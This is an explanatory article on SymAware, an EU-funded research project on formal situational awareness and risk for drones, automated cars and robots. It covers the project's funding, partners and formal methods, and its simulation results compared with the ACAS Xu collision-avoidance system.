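# SymAware: an EU-funded project on situational awareness in multi-agent systems

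## The project, its funding and its partners

SymAware is a European research project on how drones, cars and robots can track their surroundings, and the risks in them, well enough to work safely with one another and with people. It began on October 1, 2022. The European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme that backs early and risky technology, funds the project. Its full name is "Symbolic logic framework for situational awareness in mixed autonomy". It is "symbolic" because the researchers write what a machine knows, and what it must and must not do, as formulas that a computer can calculate with.

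Human operators do a lot of safety work that nobody has had to build into the vehicle. Pilots who meet bad weather tell air traffic control and other pilots about it. Drivers who notice children playing near the road change how they drive, in case one runs out. The partners give both examples in *Symbolic logic framework for situational awareness in mixed autonomy*, their report on the project's first year on CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research projects. When a vehicle flies or drives itself and a person steps in only in special circumstances, most of that caution is lost, and SymAware's partners want to replace it.

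In this field, an agent is a drone, car, robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in the same environment, usually exchanging information. Mixed autonomy means that autonomous machines and people operate in the same space, as when self-driving cars share a road with human drivers.

Situational awareness, a concept from the study of pilots and other operators, means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard account in 1995. SymAware's partners start from it but object that it describes people. A theory of how pilots think can guide training or cockpit design, but a drone's software needs quantities that it can store, update and send to other drones. SymAware therefore defines situational awareness as a set of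 such quantities, which cover, among other things, the intent of other agents and the risk of an accident. This definition doesn't require a machine to have experiences, which matters because the call that funded the project was partly about consciousness.

### The "Awareness Inside" call

The European Innovation Council (EIC) opened the call in June 2021 and closed it on October 27. "Awareness Inside" was one of five themes in that year's Pathfinder Challenges, a scheme in which the EIC sets a topic and picks a group of projects to work on it side by side. The call text, *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, starts from the premise that no artificial system is yet truly aware and that researchers have struggled to agree on what being aware would mean. It also reports, without outright endorsing, the practical argument that people may never accept robots, chatbots or decision-support systems as partners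 they can trust unless they can credit these systems with some awareness and real understanding.

Applicants had to address three outcomes. They had to propose new concepts of awareness that apply to systems other than humans, with some idea of how to recognise or measure that awareness. They had to show that awareness improves a technology, for example its performance or reliability, through a proof of principle or a prototype tested in the laboratory. Finally, they had to define an approach to "awareness engineering", including its tools, limits, and ethical and regulatory requirements, and take part in the public debate about it.

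SymAware's plan follows this order closely. Of the six objectives on the project's CORDIS fact sheet, four concern the formal description of awareness, including knowledge and risk. The fifth is to demonstrate the results in aviation and on the road, and the sixth to identify what ethical and trustworthy awareness requires when people and agents interact. The EIC's own examples of a suitable demonstration included safer robots and self-driving cars, so the project was close to what it was looking for.

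The EIC accepted only projects with at least three partners and required proposals to comply with the Trustworthy AI principles. A European Commission expert group published these principles, which include human oversight and technical robustness, in 2019. The requirement applied to proposals, so it is not evidence of how safe the resulting systems are.

The EIC chose 39 projects across all five themes from 403 eligible proposals, about one in ten, according to Engineers Ireland's *NUI Galway green hydrogen project to receive European Innovation Council funding*. Eight of the 39 came under "Awareness Inside". The table lists the coordinator, length and funding of each of these eight at selection, as given in the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*.

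| Project | Subject | Coordinator at selection | Months | Recommended EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMBIOTIK | Data displays that adapt to their user | University of Luxembourg | 48 | €3,990,875 |
| METATOOL | Robots that invent tools | Technical University of Madrid | 48 | €3,988,339 |
| SymAware | Situational awareness and risk in multi-agent systems | Newcastle University | 36 | €3,980,293 |
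| CAVAA | Awareness of what an agent cannot observe directly | Radboud University | 48 | €3,955,419 |
| VALAWAI | AI that represents human values | Spanish National Research Council | 48 | €3,927,059 |
| EMERGE | Shared awareness among very simple robots | University of Pisa | 48 | €3,644,196 |
| ASTOUND | A chatbot built on a theory of consciousness | Indeep AI | 36 | €3,330,898 |
| SUSTAIN | Buildings that sense the mood of the people in them | Aalto University | 42 | €2,550,196 |

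SymAware is easy to confuse with SYMBIOTIK, which has a similar name and the same funder. SYMBIOTIK, named after symbiosis, works on information displays rather than the coordination of drones or cars. Its researchers want the displays to respond to the situation and emotions of people who must decide quickly, in places such as emergency rooms and command centres, according to its CORDIS fact sheet.

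The eight projects never shared a definition of awareness. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by researchers from all eight, describes their differences. For ASTOUND, awareness is almost a synonym of consciousness, while EMERGE sets the two in direct opposition. For METATOOL's researchers, it means a robot monitoring its own uncertainty. SymAware has one of the most modest definitions, the ability of agents to recognise and comprehend what is happening outside them, especially when people are present. This modesty probably helps, because a researcher can check whether a drone has correctly estimated the position and intent of a nearby aircraft, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot is conscious.

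The projects have worked together to some extent, as the European Innovation Council (EIC) wanted. Besides the joint paper, the EIC mentions a special session at ICAART 2024, a conference on agents and artificial intelligence, as well as workshops and an art-and-science event at the Venice Biennale.

How far this counts as EU funding for AI safety depends on what "safety" means. The EIC funded research on awareness. SymAware's partners want vehicles and robots to operate safely, so that, for instance, a drone keeps its distance from a helicopter or a car does not hit a pedestrian. VALAWAI is closer to what AI researchers usually call alignment. Its partners want AI that can represent human values and justify its behaviour by them, and in CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* they say that merely aligning systems with curated data is not enough. SymAware's partners take a system's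 goals and safety rules as given and study how agents can meet them with incomplete information.

The European Innovation Council (EIC) has since described the mission of this group of projects on its portfolio page, *Awareness inside*, as being to "strengthen the European position in the race for future Generative AI" by adding functions associated with consciousness or awareness. The 2021 call text does not mention generative AI, which seems to have little connection with SymAware's research on controlling physical machines. The page reflects the EIC's current priorities more than SymAware's original aims.

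### The money

SymAware's recommended funding on the selection list is €3,980,293 over 36 months. This is the third-largest amount among the eight recommended projects, which total €29,367,275. It is the largest per month, at about €110,000, because most of the others run for 48 months.

These figures come from a copy of the list on the website of Confindustria Lombardia, an Italian employers' association. The copy looks faithful. It lists 39 projects, the number the EIC selected, and its figure of €3,455,692 for the Galway hydrogen project agrees with the €3.4 million that Engineers Ireland reported.

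A recommended contribution is the sum proposed at selection, and the sum in the signed grant can differ. The difference may be tiny, as with VALAWAI, where the European Innovation Council gives the contribution as €3,926,432.26, about €627 below the recommendation. If SymAware's grant changed as little, €3.98 million is a very good estimate.

The €3.98 million is best read as the recommended figure, which may differ from the final grant. SymAware changed coordinator after selection, and the partners may have had to redraw the budget. The EIC's portfolio page also puts the total budget of the eight projects at €27 million, about €2.4 million less than the sum of the recommendations. The EIC does not explain the gap. Some grants may have been smaller than planned, or the page may leave out certain partners or costs. The list does not divide the €3.98 million among the partners.

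The 36-month project began on October 1, 2022, so it was due to end on September 30, 2025, unless the EIC granted an extension. A few of the project's papers are dated 2026, which is only weak evidence of an extension because journals and conferences often publish work many months after researchers finish it.

### The partners

Royal NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, lists six partners on its page about the project. Three are in the Netherlands, two in Sweden and one in Germany.

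The German partner is the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, where Sadegh Soudjani works on methods for proving that a controller (the rule or program that turns what an agent knows into its next action) will behave as intended. MPI-SWS also leads the project's software development. Eindhoven University of Technology, with Sofie Haesaert, is responsible for much of the research on risk. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Dimos Dimarogonas and colleagues study how groups of agents can divide up a task and coordinate. Uppsala University contributes expertise on people through Ginevra Castellano's group, which studies how humans interact with robots and when they trust them.

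The remaining two partners are closer to industry. NLR, where Sybert Stroeve works on the project, supplies the aviation case, on drone traffic over cities. Siemens takes part through its industrial software business in Helmond and works with Eindhoven on automated driving. Both know what operators and manufacturers need, though neither runs a fleet of drones or automated vehicles.

The project's coordinator is almost certainly the Max Planck Society, acting for MPI-SWS, its institute in Kaiserslautern. The CORDIS fact sheet gives the coordinator a Munich address with the postcode 80539, where the society has its headquarters, and MPI-SWS is the only German institution among NLR's six partners. The selection list names Newcastle University as coordinator, but Newcastle is not one of those six partners.

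Neither the selection list nor CORDIS gives a reason for the change. No source on the project confirms that it was due to Britain's departure from the EU, which had left British universities in an uncertain position in Horizon Europe at the time. Newcastle kept some involvement in the research. One contributor to the project's main software paper, *SymAware* (2024), works at the university's School of Computing, and Soudjani has published papers under both Newcastle and MPI-SWS affiliations.

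### Six work packages

EU projects divide their work into packages, each with its own tasks and responsible teams. SymAware has six for research, and the partners describe them in their report on the year to September 30, 2023:

1. A mathematical framework for awareness in multi-agent systems, and a software toolkit for building such systems. The framework uses temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time, such as "always avoid collision". KTH contributes models and MPI-SWS leads the software.
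2. Awareness of space and time. KTH develops ways to break a task for the whole group into tasks for individual agents, with regard to which agents can communicate with which. With Uppsala it also designs a model of human users.
3. Awareness of risk. Eindhoven works on measuring risk and on predicting the situations an agent may meet, while Uppsala looks for good ways to convey risk to people.
4. Awareness of knowledge. MPI-SWS develops methods by which one or more agents can make decisions in a changing environment on the basis of what they know.
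5. Two use cases. NLR has drawn up an operational concept for drone traffic, and Eindhoven and Siemens choose driving scenarios for tests of automated cars.
6. Trustworthy interaction between people and agents. Uppsala has run a design study with participants on autonomous vehicles, and planned a second study on how the information that a vehicle shares affects people.

The packages depend on one another. The first is meant to collect the results of the rest. For example, a measure of risk from Eindhoven could become a component in the MPI-SWS software, which NLR could then test on simulated drone traffic. A research consortium can easily produce six good but separate lines of work, so one of the more interesting questions is whether the results are combined in this way.

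The partners also promised to go beyond the state of the art with a Python framework, methods for assigning risks and tasks among different kinds of agent, and a way to build up the control of a large group from smaller parts. They further promised algorithms that use knowledge and intent to make autonomous systems safer and more efficient, a new risk metric to speed up safety assessment, and guidelines for ethical and trustworthy interaction in aviation and road traffic. They did not promise a vehicle or certified product, which is normal for a Pathfinder grant because the scheme funds early-stage research.

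### The public record of results

The Italian-language results page on CORDIS lists 56 SymAware publications, including conference papers, journal articles and two poster abstracts. It lists only one deliverable (a document or product that a project owes its funder), which is the public website. In their first-year report, the partners refer to two others, one that sets out a framework of awareness and one that describes the work up to then in detail. Outsiders who want to judge SymAware therefore have to rely mainly on its papers.

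The 56 papers are mostly mathematical. Soudjani is an author of 36 of them, Haesaert of 14 and Dimarogonas of 7, with some overlap. Castellano is an author of 6, Stroeve of 3, and Mohsen Alirezaei, the Siemens researcher who co-wrote the joint paper on awareness, of 2. These counts are a poor measure of effort, since a study with human participants or a detailed traffic simulation can take far longer than proving a theorem.

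Only three of the titles contain the word "awareness", and five more have a compound such as "risk-aware" or "intent-aware". Eleven mention aircraft, road vehicles, delivery robots or their pilots. Most of the others are about designing controllers that provably meet a specification (a precise statement of what a system must and must not do), often when the designer does not fully know how the system behaves. These are general problems in control theory, and the methods could serve a power plant as well as a drone or a car. The project's framework needs them, but many would fit equally well in a project that was not about awareness.

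A few papers are far from the project's stated aim. One applies barrier certificates to quantum systems. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, proving that the system stays safe. Several other papers on the list use barrier certificates for more ordinary machines, so the quantum paper is linked to the project by its method. Another paper presents a dataset of children telling stories together, and a third is about robots that give people social assistance. Two more had circulated as preprints in March and August 2022, before the project started.

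Researchers often work under several grants at once and credit each one that paid for part of their time, so the total of 56 papers is a poor measure of how much the EU's money has added to knowledge about situational awareness. A much smaller group of papers deals directly with that subject, including the work on a formal model of awareness, the simulations of drones and cars, and the studies with drivers and remote pilots.

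## How the theory defines awareness and limits risk

SymAware's theory starts from a diagram of a single agent, which Della Santina and colleagues reproduce in the joint paper on awareness. The diagram has six blocks: knowledge, perception, communication, situational awareness, planning and control, and the physical system.

In a drone carrying a parcel across a city, for example, the knowledge block stores information that changes slowly, such as a map and the delivery task. The perception block turns sensor readings into estimates of where the drone is, how fast it is moving and what is near it. The communication block exchanges information with other agents. The situational awareness block combines all this into a short summary of the drone's circumstances, which the planning and control block uses to pick the next action, such as a turn or a climb. The physical system is the drone itself.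 Once it has moved, its sensors measure the new situation and the cycle repeats.

Most of these blocks are standard in robotics, but the separate awareness block, whose contents one agent can send to another, is more unusual. *SymAware* illustrates the benefit with two warehouse robots. If each robot commits to staying in its own region, they need to calculate collision risk only where the regions overlap, which saves computing time and energy.

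### What an agent stores

At every time step, each agent stores four quantities:

- a belief about the current state, such as its own position and speed and any obstacles nearby
- an intent
- an uncertainty, meaning how far the belief may be from the truth
- a risk

If nothing in the system is random, the belief is simply the true state and the agent can drop the uncertainty.

The two papers describe intent a little differently. Della Santina and colleagues use the term for what an agent works out about others, either from their messages or by watching them. In the software paper, it means the agent's own intent, which the controller records when choosing an action. The two descriptions fit together when agents share what they store, because one drone's recorded intent then becomes information for another. A pedestrian sends no such messages, so a car has to guess their intent by watching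 them.

The agent then updates all four quantities with a function that *SymAware* writes as f_SA. Its inputs are the action the agent has just taken and the current awareness and past states of every agent. This is the fully connected case, but in practice an agent usually interacts only with its neighbours.

The researchers leave f_SA for the designer of each system to supply. The formal model specifies which quantities an agent keeps and what they can depend on, but gives no method for estimating, for example, whether a pedestrian is about to cross. The designer has to find an update rule and a controller that together make the agent meet its specification.

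### Temporal logic

Researchers write these specifications in temporal logic. The building blocks are statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the drone is over the landing pad". Operators combine them:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | The drone is not over the school |
| p ∧ q | p and q | It is over the pad and has stopped |
| p ∨ q | p or q | It is over pad A or pad B |
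| ○p | p at the next step | It will be over the pad one step from now |
| p U q | p holds until q happens | It stays high until it reaches the pad |
| ◇p | p happens eventually | It reaches the pad at some point |
| □p | p always holds | It never leaves the permitted area |

One benchmark in *SySCoRe* (van Huijgevoort, Schön and colleagues, 2023) is a package delivery. An agent must pick up a package in region p₁ and bring it to region p₃. If it enters region p₂ on the way, it loses the package and has to fetch another. The specification is ◇(p₁ ∧ (¬p₂ U p₃)), which means that the agent must at some point be in p₁ and from then on avoid p₂ until it reaches p₃.

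A variant called signal temporal logic adds clock time and measured quantities, so an engineer can write "between 10 and 20 seconds from now, stay within 3 metres of this point". It also gives a margin, which measures by how much the agent met or missed the requirement.

The project also uses temporal logic to express knowledge. A typical formula has the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system will behave like that". For a car, it might be "if other drivers stop at red lights, the car will never enter an occupied junction". By the ordinary rules of logic, such a formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if another driver runs a red light, the car can satisfy its specification and still crash.

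### Risk as a probability

A drone in gusty wind can rarely be certain of meeting its specification. SymAware's researchers therefore define risk as the probability that the specification fails. The designer chooses the highest acceptable risk, ε, and looks for a controller with

P(specification holds) > 1 − ε.

Suppose a drone's flight takes 40 steps, and at each step the chance of breaking the specification is at most 0.001. The chance of breaking it at any point in the flight is at most 40 × 0.001 = 0.04, which meets a risk limit of 0.05. This bound holds even if the failures are related, for example because one gust affects several steps in a row. It is crude, though, because at 1,000 steps it reaches 1, and every probability is at most 1.

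This definition of risk is narrower than the one safety engineers normally use, which combines the likelihood of an accident with its severity. Here, a parcel that arrives one second late and a collision with a helicopter both count equally as failures. A designer can partly account for severity by writing separate specifications with separate limits.

### From a specification to a controller

A drone can be in infinitely many positions, so no computer can check them all. SySCoRe, a toolbox for the MATLAB programming environment, solves a simpler problem instead and keeps track of the error this introduces. Eindhoven researchers wrote the toolbox with Soudjani and a colleague, both then at Newcastle.

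The user supplies a specification and a model of how the system moves, including its noise (random disturbances such as gusts). SySCoRe then works in six steps:

1. It translates the specification into an automaton, a small diagram that tracks progress through the task, such as "no package yet", "carrying a package" and "delivered".
2. It divides the space of possible states into a grid and treats each cell as a single state.
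3. It calculates how far the simple model can drift from the original. The result has two parts, a distance and a small probability that the two models end up further apart than that.
4. It finds the best action for each combination of grid cell and progress in the task. It is deliberately pessimistic here. At every step, it subtracts the small probability from the chance of success and assumes the worst position within the error distance.
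5. It turns the result into a controller for the original system.
6. It runs the controller in simulation.

The result is a controller with a guaranteed minimum probability of success on the original model. SySCoRe stops subtracting once a run has completed the task, so the guarantee, unlike the sum in the drone illustration, doesn't weaken steadily as the time allowed gets longer. Even a task with no deadline can therefore have a useful bound.

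In the delivery benchmark, the agent moves on a square map 12 units wide. Van Huijgevoort and colleagues divided the map into 400 × 400 cells. The error distance was 0.075 units. The whole calculation took about 11 seconds on an ordinary quad-core computer. From the best starting positions, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.663.

That guarantee is valid but far too weak for flying a drone, because it allows a risk of up to 33.7% and the limit in the drone illustration is 5%. The true risk may be lower, since 0.663 is only a lower bound. The benchmark is also hard, with random pushes of typically about 0.45 units per step when the agent's own control input is at most 1.

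On a different benchmark, keeping a room within half a degree of 20°C for six time steps, SySCoRe guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.9035 in 113 seconds. SReachTools, a more specialised program, guaranteed at least 0.99 in under 5 seconds, but it cannot handle the delivery task, so SySCoRe's advantage is the range of problems it can handle. The room result also has a gap, because the toolbox does not guarantee that one term in the controller's correction for the simplified model stays within the 22.5% of the available control range that van Huijgevoort and colleagues gave it.

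The 2023 version of SySCoRe supports only Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and users have to tune settings such as the grid size by hand. Its developers were working on support for other kinds. According to CORDIS, a journal paper on a second version, SySCoRe 2.0, followed in 2025.

The bigger difficulty is that the number of grid cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 400 cells per dimension has 160,000 cells in two dimensions and 25.6 billion in four. Even a simple model of one drone needs six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. SySCoRe can sometimes reduce the number of dimensions first, as it did in the room benchmark, where it reduced seven to two. A whole fleet would still have too many dimensions for one grid, so the project also needs ways to divide the work.

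### Dividing a team's task

In many team tasks, an agent has to keep a certain position relative to another. This is harder when the two are out of radio range and cannot communicate, because the controllers researchers have designed for such tasks require the other agent's position.

When agents share a task but cannot communicate directly, the method in *A Communication Consistent Approach to Signal Temporal Logic Task Decomposition* (Marchesini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the task with several smaller ones along a chain of agents that can communicate. In one example with six drones, drones 1 and 4 share a task but have no link, so the method passes the task through drones 2 and 3.

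In a made-up example, drone 4 must stay 30 metres east of drone 1, give or take 3 metres. The method could tell each drone in the chain to stay 10 metres east of the previous one, give or take 1 metre. If all three pairs manage this, their errors add up to at most 3 metres and the original task is met, although drones 1 and 4 never exchange a message. Longer chains leave each pair less room for error, so an optimisation procedure looks for the split that wastes as little of the original tolerance as possible. The agents can share this computation.

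The method can also reduce flexibility in timing. If drones 1 and 4 have to be in position throughout a period, each pair in the chain has to be in position for that same period. But if drones 1 and 4 only have to be in position at some moment within the period, the method must choose the moment in advance, because all the pairs have to be in position at once.

The method needs several conditions on who communicates with whom:

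- Two agents can have a link only if they are within radio range of each other.
- A chain of links must join every agent to every other.
- The links must not form loops, so agents have to switch off any surplus ones. With loops, the optimisation becomes much harder and the agents can no longer divide it up.
- The links chosen at the start must last. Marchesini and colleagues assume that a separate controller keeps linked agents within range.
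- Every pair must be able to do its task without leaving radio range.

These conditions make a team fragile. Six drones linked without loops have five links, and losing any link cuts the team in two. A follow-up by Marchesini, Moro and colleagues (2026) addresses this with a framework that reassigns tasks as the communication network changes.

The smaller tasks must also not contradict one another, for example by requiring a drone to be both east and west of its neighbour at the same moment. Marchesini and colleagues describe five kinds of conflict and give conditions that prevent them. They conjecture that tasks for pairs of agents cannot conflict in any other way, and leave conflicts between a pair's task and an individual agent's task for later work.

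The method only handles tasks of the form "stay inside this region", where the region has flat sides and no holes or dents. This suits formation flying but not a task like "stay at least 10 metres away from me in every direction", where the permitted region has a hole in the middle, so something else has to prevent collisions. The paper also models the drones' movements without randomness. The method shows that completing the small tasks together completes the large one, but it doesn't quantify the risk.

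### If the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about a controller covers only the model used in the proof. If the real machine or the wind behaves differently, the guarantee may not hold. In the drone illustration, suppose strong gusts are more common than the model assumes, and the chance of failure at each step is really 0.01. The bound for the flight rises from 0.04 to 0.4, which is eight times the limit, and the mathematics alone would not reveal the mistake.

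This is a problem for every formal method, and SymAware's researchers have worked on it a good deal. One partial answer is to treat some numbers in the model as unknown. *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach behind SySCoRe to models with uncertain parameters, which could include the weight of a drone carrying an unknown parcel. The general form of the model still has to be right.

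Eleftherios Vlahakis, Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas instead rely on recorded data in *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper for the 2025 Conference on Decision and Control that appears on CORDIS. The paper is about teams whose members share tasks and face random disturbances, a combination that the work on splitting tasks does not cover.

The "conformal" in the title refers to conformal prediction, a statistical technique that doesn't assume the noise has a particular distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 flights, measure how far each one strayed from its predicted path, and take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. There is then at least a 95% chance that the error on the next flight will be no larger than that. This holds only if the next flight takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Errors on calm days are a poor guide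 to errors in a storm, and a new controller may take the drone into situations that the old recordings don't cover.

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the whole system as a black box, including any neural network that controls it. The software, also called LUCID, needs only a set of recorded transitions (each a state, the action taken and the next state) and a description of the starting and unsafe regions. It uses these to try to build a barrier certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones.

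When randomness is involved, the certificate works like a danger score. The score is at most η wherever the system can start and at least 1 wherever it is unsafe, and on average it rises by no more than c per step. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least 1 − (η + cT). With made-up values of η = 0.005, c = 0.001 and T = 40, the probability is at least 0.955. Like the simple sum for the drone, this bound weakens with every step, and Casablanca and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too pessimistic.

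Finding c is hard without a model. LUCID estimates the average next score from recorded transitions that began in similar situations. Because an estimate from a finite set of recordings can be inaccurate, LUCID also allows for a range of behaviours around it. The user can adjust the width of this range, called the robustness radius.

LUCID thus replaces assumptions about the model with assumptions about the data. The recorded transitions must show the complete state of the system and be independent of one another, whereas successive moments of a single drive are closely related. The system must respond smoothly to small changes, and the noise must follow the same pattern at every step. If the robustness radius is too small, the certificate may be wrong, and if it is too large, the guarantee may be too weak to use.

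The sampling may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Casablanca and colleagues assume that the recordings start from points spread evenly over all possible states, including unsafe ones. Engineers won't put a real car into hundreds of near-collisions to collect these recordings, so they would probably use a simulator. The guarantee would then depend again on how accurate a model is.

The current version of LUCID can only certify an existing controller. Casablanca and colleagues plan for later versions to design safe controllers as well.

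## What the software and the simulations tested

SymAware's partners tested their ideas mostly in simulation, partly with a Python framework also called SymAware. They had put a first version online by September 2023, according to CORDIS. *SymAware*, the 2024 paper, describes the framework and sets out the formal model of awareness.

### The Python framework

In the framework, an agent is a collection of components that share one store of the agent's awareness and knowledge. Each component does one job, such as perception or control. A user can replace one component, for example to try another way of calculating risk, without changing the others.

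Each component runs in two steps. The compute step calculates a new value from the stored information, and the update step writes the result back. In the paper's sample controller, the compute step subtracts the robot's position from its goal to find the direction to move. The update step then sends this direction to the simulated robot as a command and records an intent.

In synchronous mode, the components run one after another in a fixed order. This makes mistakes easy to trace, but one slow component delays the others. In asynchronous mode, each component runs in its own loop, so a drone could update its position often and its risk estimate less often. The components still run one at a time by default, and users have to add multiprocessing to run them simultaneously.

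The framework relies on other programs to simulate physics. It has basic support for PyBullet, a general physics simulator; Pymunk, which works in two dimensions; and Prescan, a driving simulator from Siemens. Users can switch between them with few changes to their code. They can also let an agent read the true positions of everything directly from the simulator. This is convenient for testing a controller, but it doesn't test whether real sensors would have found those positions.

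The paper claims that three demonstrations confirm the framework is efficient, but it reports no run times and doesn't compare the framework with any other tool. The demonstrations are still useful because they show that quite different controllers can run in the same framework.

### Drones in formation and robots in a warehouse

In one demonstration, five simulated drones visit two targets while holding a formation that changes over time. Drone 1 shares a task with each of the other four, and each drone stores only the tasks that involve it. At every step, drone 1 sends drone 2 the worst effect its next move could have on their shared formation. Drone 2 then picks the smallest movement that compensates for that effect, and drones 3, 4 and 5 do the same.

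The links between the drones form no loops, as in the project's method for splitting up tasks. KTH researchers had already proved that drones controlled this way meet the whole specification, so the simulation mainly checks that the controller also works in a physics engine.

In another demonstration, four robots fetch packages from three collection points in a warehouse, and new orders arrive while they are working. Three orders come in at step 1 and two more at step 15, with deadlines of 7 or 10 steps, and all the robots have to go home at step 30. Robots A, B and D deliver all five packages. Robot C gets no orders because the researchers gave it the worst equipment and it would have a high risk of failing.

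In two 2024 papers listed on CORDIS, Maico Engelaar, Sofie Haesaert and colleagues describe a controller that checks whether a machine can do a new task within the permitted risk, without breaking the risk limits of the tasks it has already accepted. If it can, the controller accepts the task and changes its plan. Otherwise, it rejects the task.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot's risk of failing any task must not exceed 5%. It already has one delivery to make, with a 2% risk of failure, when a second order comes in. If a new plan gives risks of 3% for the first delivery and 4% for the second, the robot can take the order. If every plan that includes the second delivery raises the risk of the first to 8%, it has to refuse the order, even if the new order is more urgent.

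The guarantee applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The noise can be arbitrarily large, so no plan is completely safe.

The warehouse example is a single run, and the researchers chose how unreliable each robot was. It shows that the allocation responds sensibly to risk estimates, but not that a robot could discover its own faults. The description of the result says that robot B fetches from point 1 and then from point 3. This is probably a slip, because point 3 appears only in the first batch, which calls for three different robots.

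### Avoiding an aircraft whose destination is known

In the remaining demonstration, an aircraft avoids an intruder, the aviation term for the other aircraft in an encounter. The aircraft uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans a series of moves, carries out the first, and then plans again from the new position. Kordabad, Da Col and colleagues (2024) developed this version in *Robust Model Predictive Control for Aircraft Intent-Aware Collision Avoidance*. It assumes that the aircraft knows the intruder's destination or next waypoints.

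The controller uses the destination to predict the intruder's route as a Dubins path (misprinted as "Dublin path" in the framework paper). This is the shortest route between two positions, with a given heading at each end, for a vehicle with a minimum turning radius. It consists of arcs and straight lines.

The intruder may leave the Dubins path, so at each step the controller allows for three moves: the intruder turns left as sharply as it can, turns right as sharply as it can, or stays on the path. The aircraft's plan has to keep the minimum distance in every combination of these moves. Two steps give 3² = 9 combinations, but ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, far too many to plan against every second.

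The controller avoids this growth by considering deviations by the intruder only during the first few steps, then assuming that the intruder follows the Dubins path. Each step lasts one second, so nine combinations cover only two seconds of unexpected turning. Replanning helps because the controller soon detects where the intruder has actually gone, but no single plan accounts for an unexpected turn half a minute ahead.

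### The comparison with ACAS Xu

The framework paper doesn't compare this controller with existing equipment. Two other studies compare intent-based methods with ACAS Xu, a standardised detect-and-avoid system that warns a drone's remote pilot of nearby aircraft and helps keep a safe distance. ACAS Xu uses about 5 GB of precomputed tables to work out which headings are unsafe. Its inputs include the positions and speeds of the aircraft, but not their planned routes.

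*Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) shows that this can go wrong when two drones converge at a shallow angle. ACAS Xu advises a turn away from the other drone. Once the original heading looks safe again, the pilot turns back towards the planned course, meets the same drone and has to turn away again. In one simulated encounter at 45 degrees, this continued until the end of the run and added 15.5 km to the flight. Engineers call this livelock, because the drone keeps manoeuvring without reaching its destination.

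Stroeve and Kroon's alternative uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to plan a whole route, including both avoiding the other drone and getting back on course. If the risk of conflict over the next three minutes is too high, the drones share their planned routes, and one drone or a ground station plans for all of them. The algorithm builds each new route from ten-second pieces. After each piece, the drone can fly straight on or turn 20 degrees to either side. Each piece adds a fixed amount to the route's score, plus a penalty that grows with the likelihood of being close to another drone, and A* looks for the route to the destination with the lowest total score.

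The algorithm changes one drone's route at a time and keeps the others fixed. In encounters between two drones, it starts with the one that has to give way, so in the runs without random errors, the drone with right of way never had to change course.

In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested predictive control on the same encounters. Their controller plans two minutes ahead and allows for delays in the pilot's response. If a pilot takes 12 seconds to respond, the aircraft carries out the command scheduled for that moment in the plan made 12 seconds earlier, not that plan's first command.

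Both studies use eight encounters at 8,000 feet, with four crossing angles and two speed combinations. Without avoidance, the drones would collide every time. The researchers varied the response delay, added sensor errors, and equipped one drone or both. The table gives averages for the scenarios with random delays or sensor errors, except for the computing times, which are rough figures for simulating ten minutes of flight.

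| | ACAS Xu | A* | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with loss of well clear | 24.65% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Runs with a near mid-air collision | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Average distance at the closest point | 2.07 km | 2.14 km | 3.41 km |
| Average extra distance flown | 8.53 km | 0.95 km | 2.17 km |
| Computing time | 0.09 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 300 seconds |

Loss of well clear is an early sign of danger. In these encounters, it means the drones are roughly 35 seconds or less apart and on course to pass within about 1.2 km of each other. A near mid-air collision means they come within 152 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

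A* kept the drones about as far apart as ACAS Xu did, but with much shorter detours. It started guidance about 190 seconds before the closest point, compared with about 100 seconds for ACAS Xu, and usually sent one drone behind the other. Predictive control kept the drones further apart but needed far more computing, because it replans every second, whereas A* often plans only once or twice per encounter. Predictive control was also implemented in MATLAB, which may have slowed it down further.

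These results are good evidence that planning a route works better than only showing which headings to avoid, but weaker evidence for the value of knowing the other drone's intent. When only one drone had the new system, the other flew straight ahead at constant speed, so a simple projection of its movement would have predicted its route just as well. A* still did much better than ACAS Xu in those runs, probably mostly because it included the drone's own destination in the plan. To isolate the value of shared intent, researchers would need to run the same planner with and without it, preferably against another drone that turns.

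The comparison also puts ACAS Xu at a disadvantage. Stroeve and Kroon describe the encounters as problematic for it, and their simulated pilots follow its guidance exactly and return to course as soon as they can. Earlier simulations with human pilots did not produce livelock, although some pilots lost safe separation by turning back too early. The simulated pilots also respond only to the guidance for staying well clear, not to ACAS Xu's last-resort collision warnings, so the near-collision rate in the table does not estimate how often the complete system would fail.

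Where the table shows zero events in n independent runs, the true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A* had 8,000 random runs, so its rate of near-collisions in these encounters could be as high as 1 in 2,700. Predictive control apparently had ten runs per encounter and scenario, or 800 in all, which gives a limit of about 1 in 270. That limit is higher than ACAS Xu's rate of about 1 in 670, so the zero for predictive control is weak evidence that it avoids near-collisions better than ACAS Xu. The difference in loss of well clear is much too large to be due to chance.

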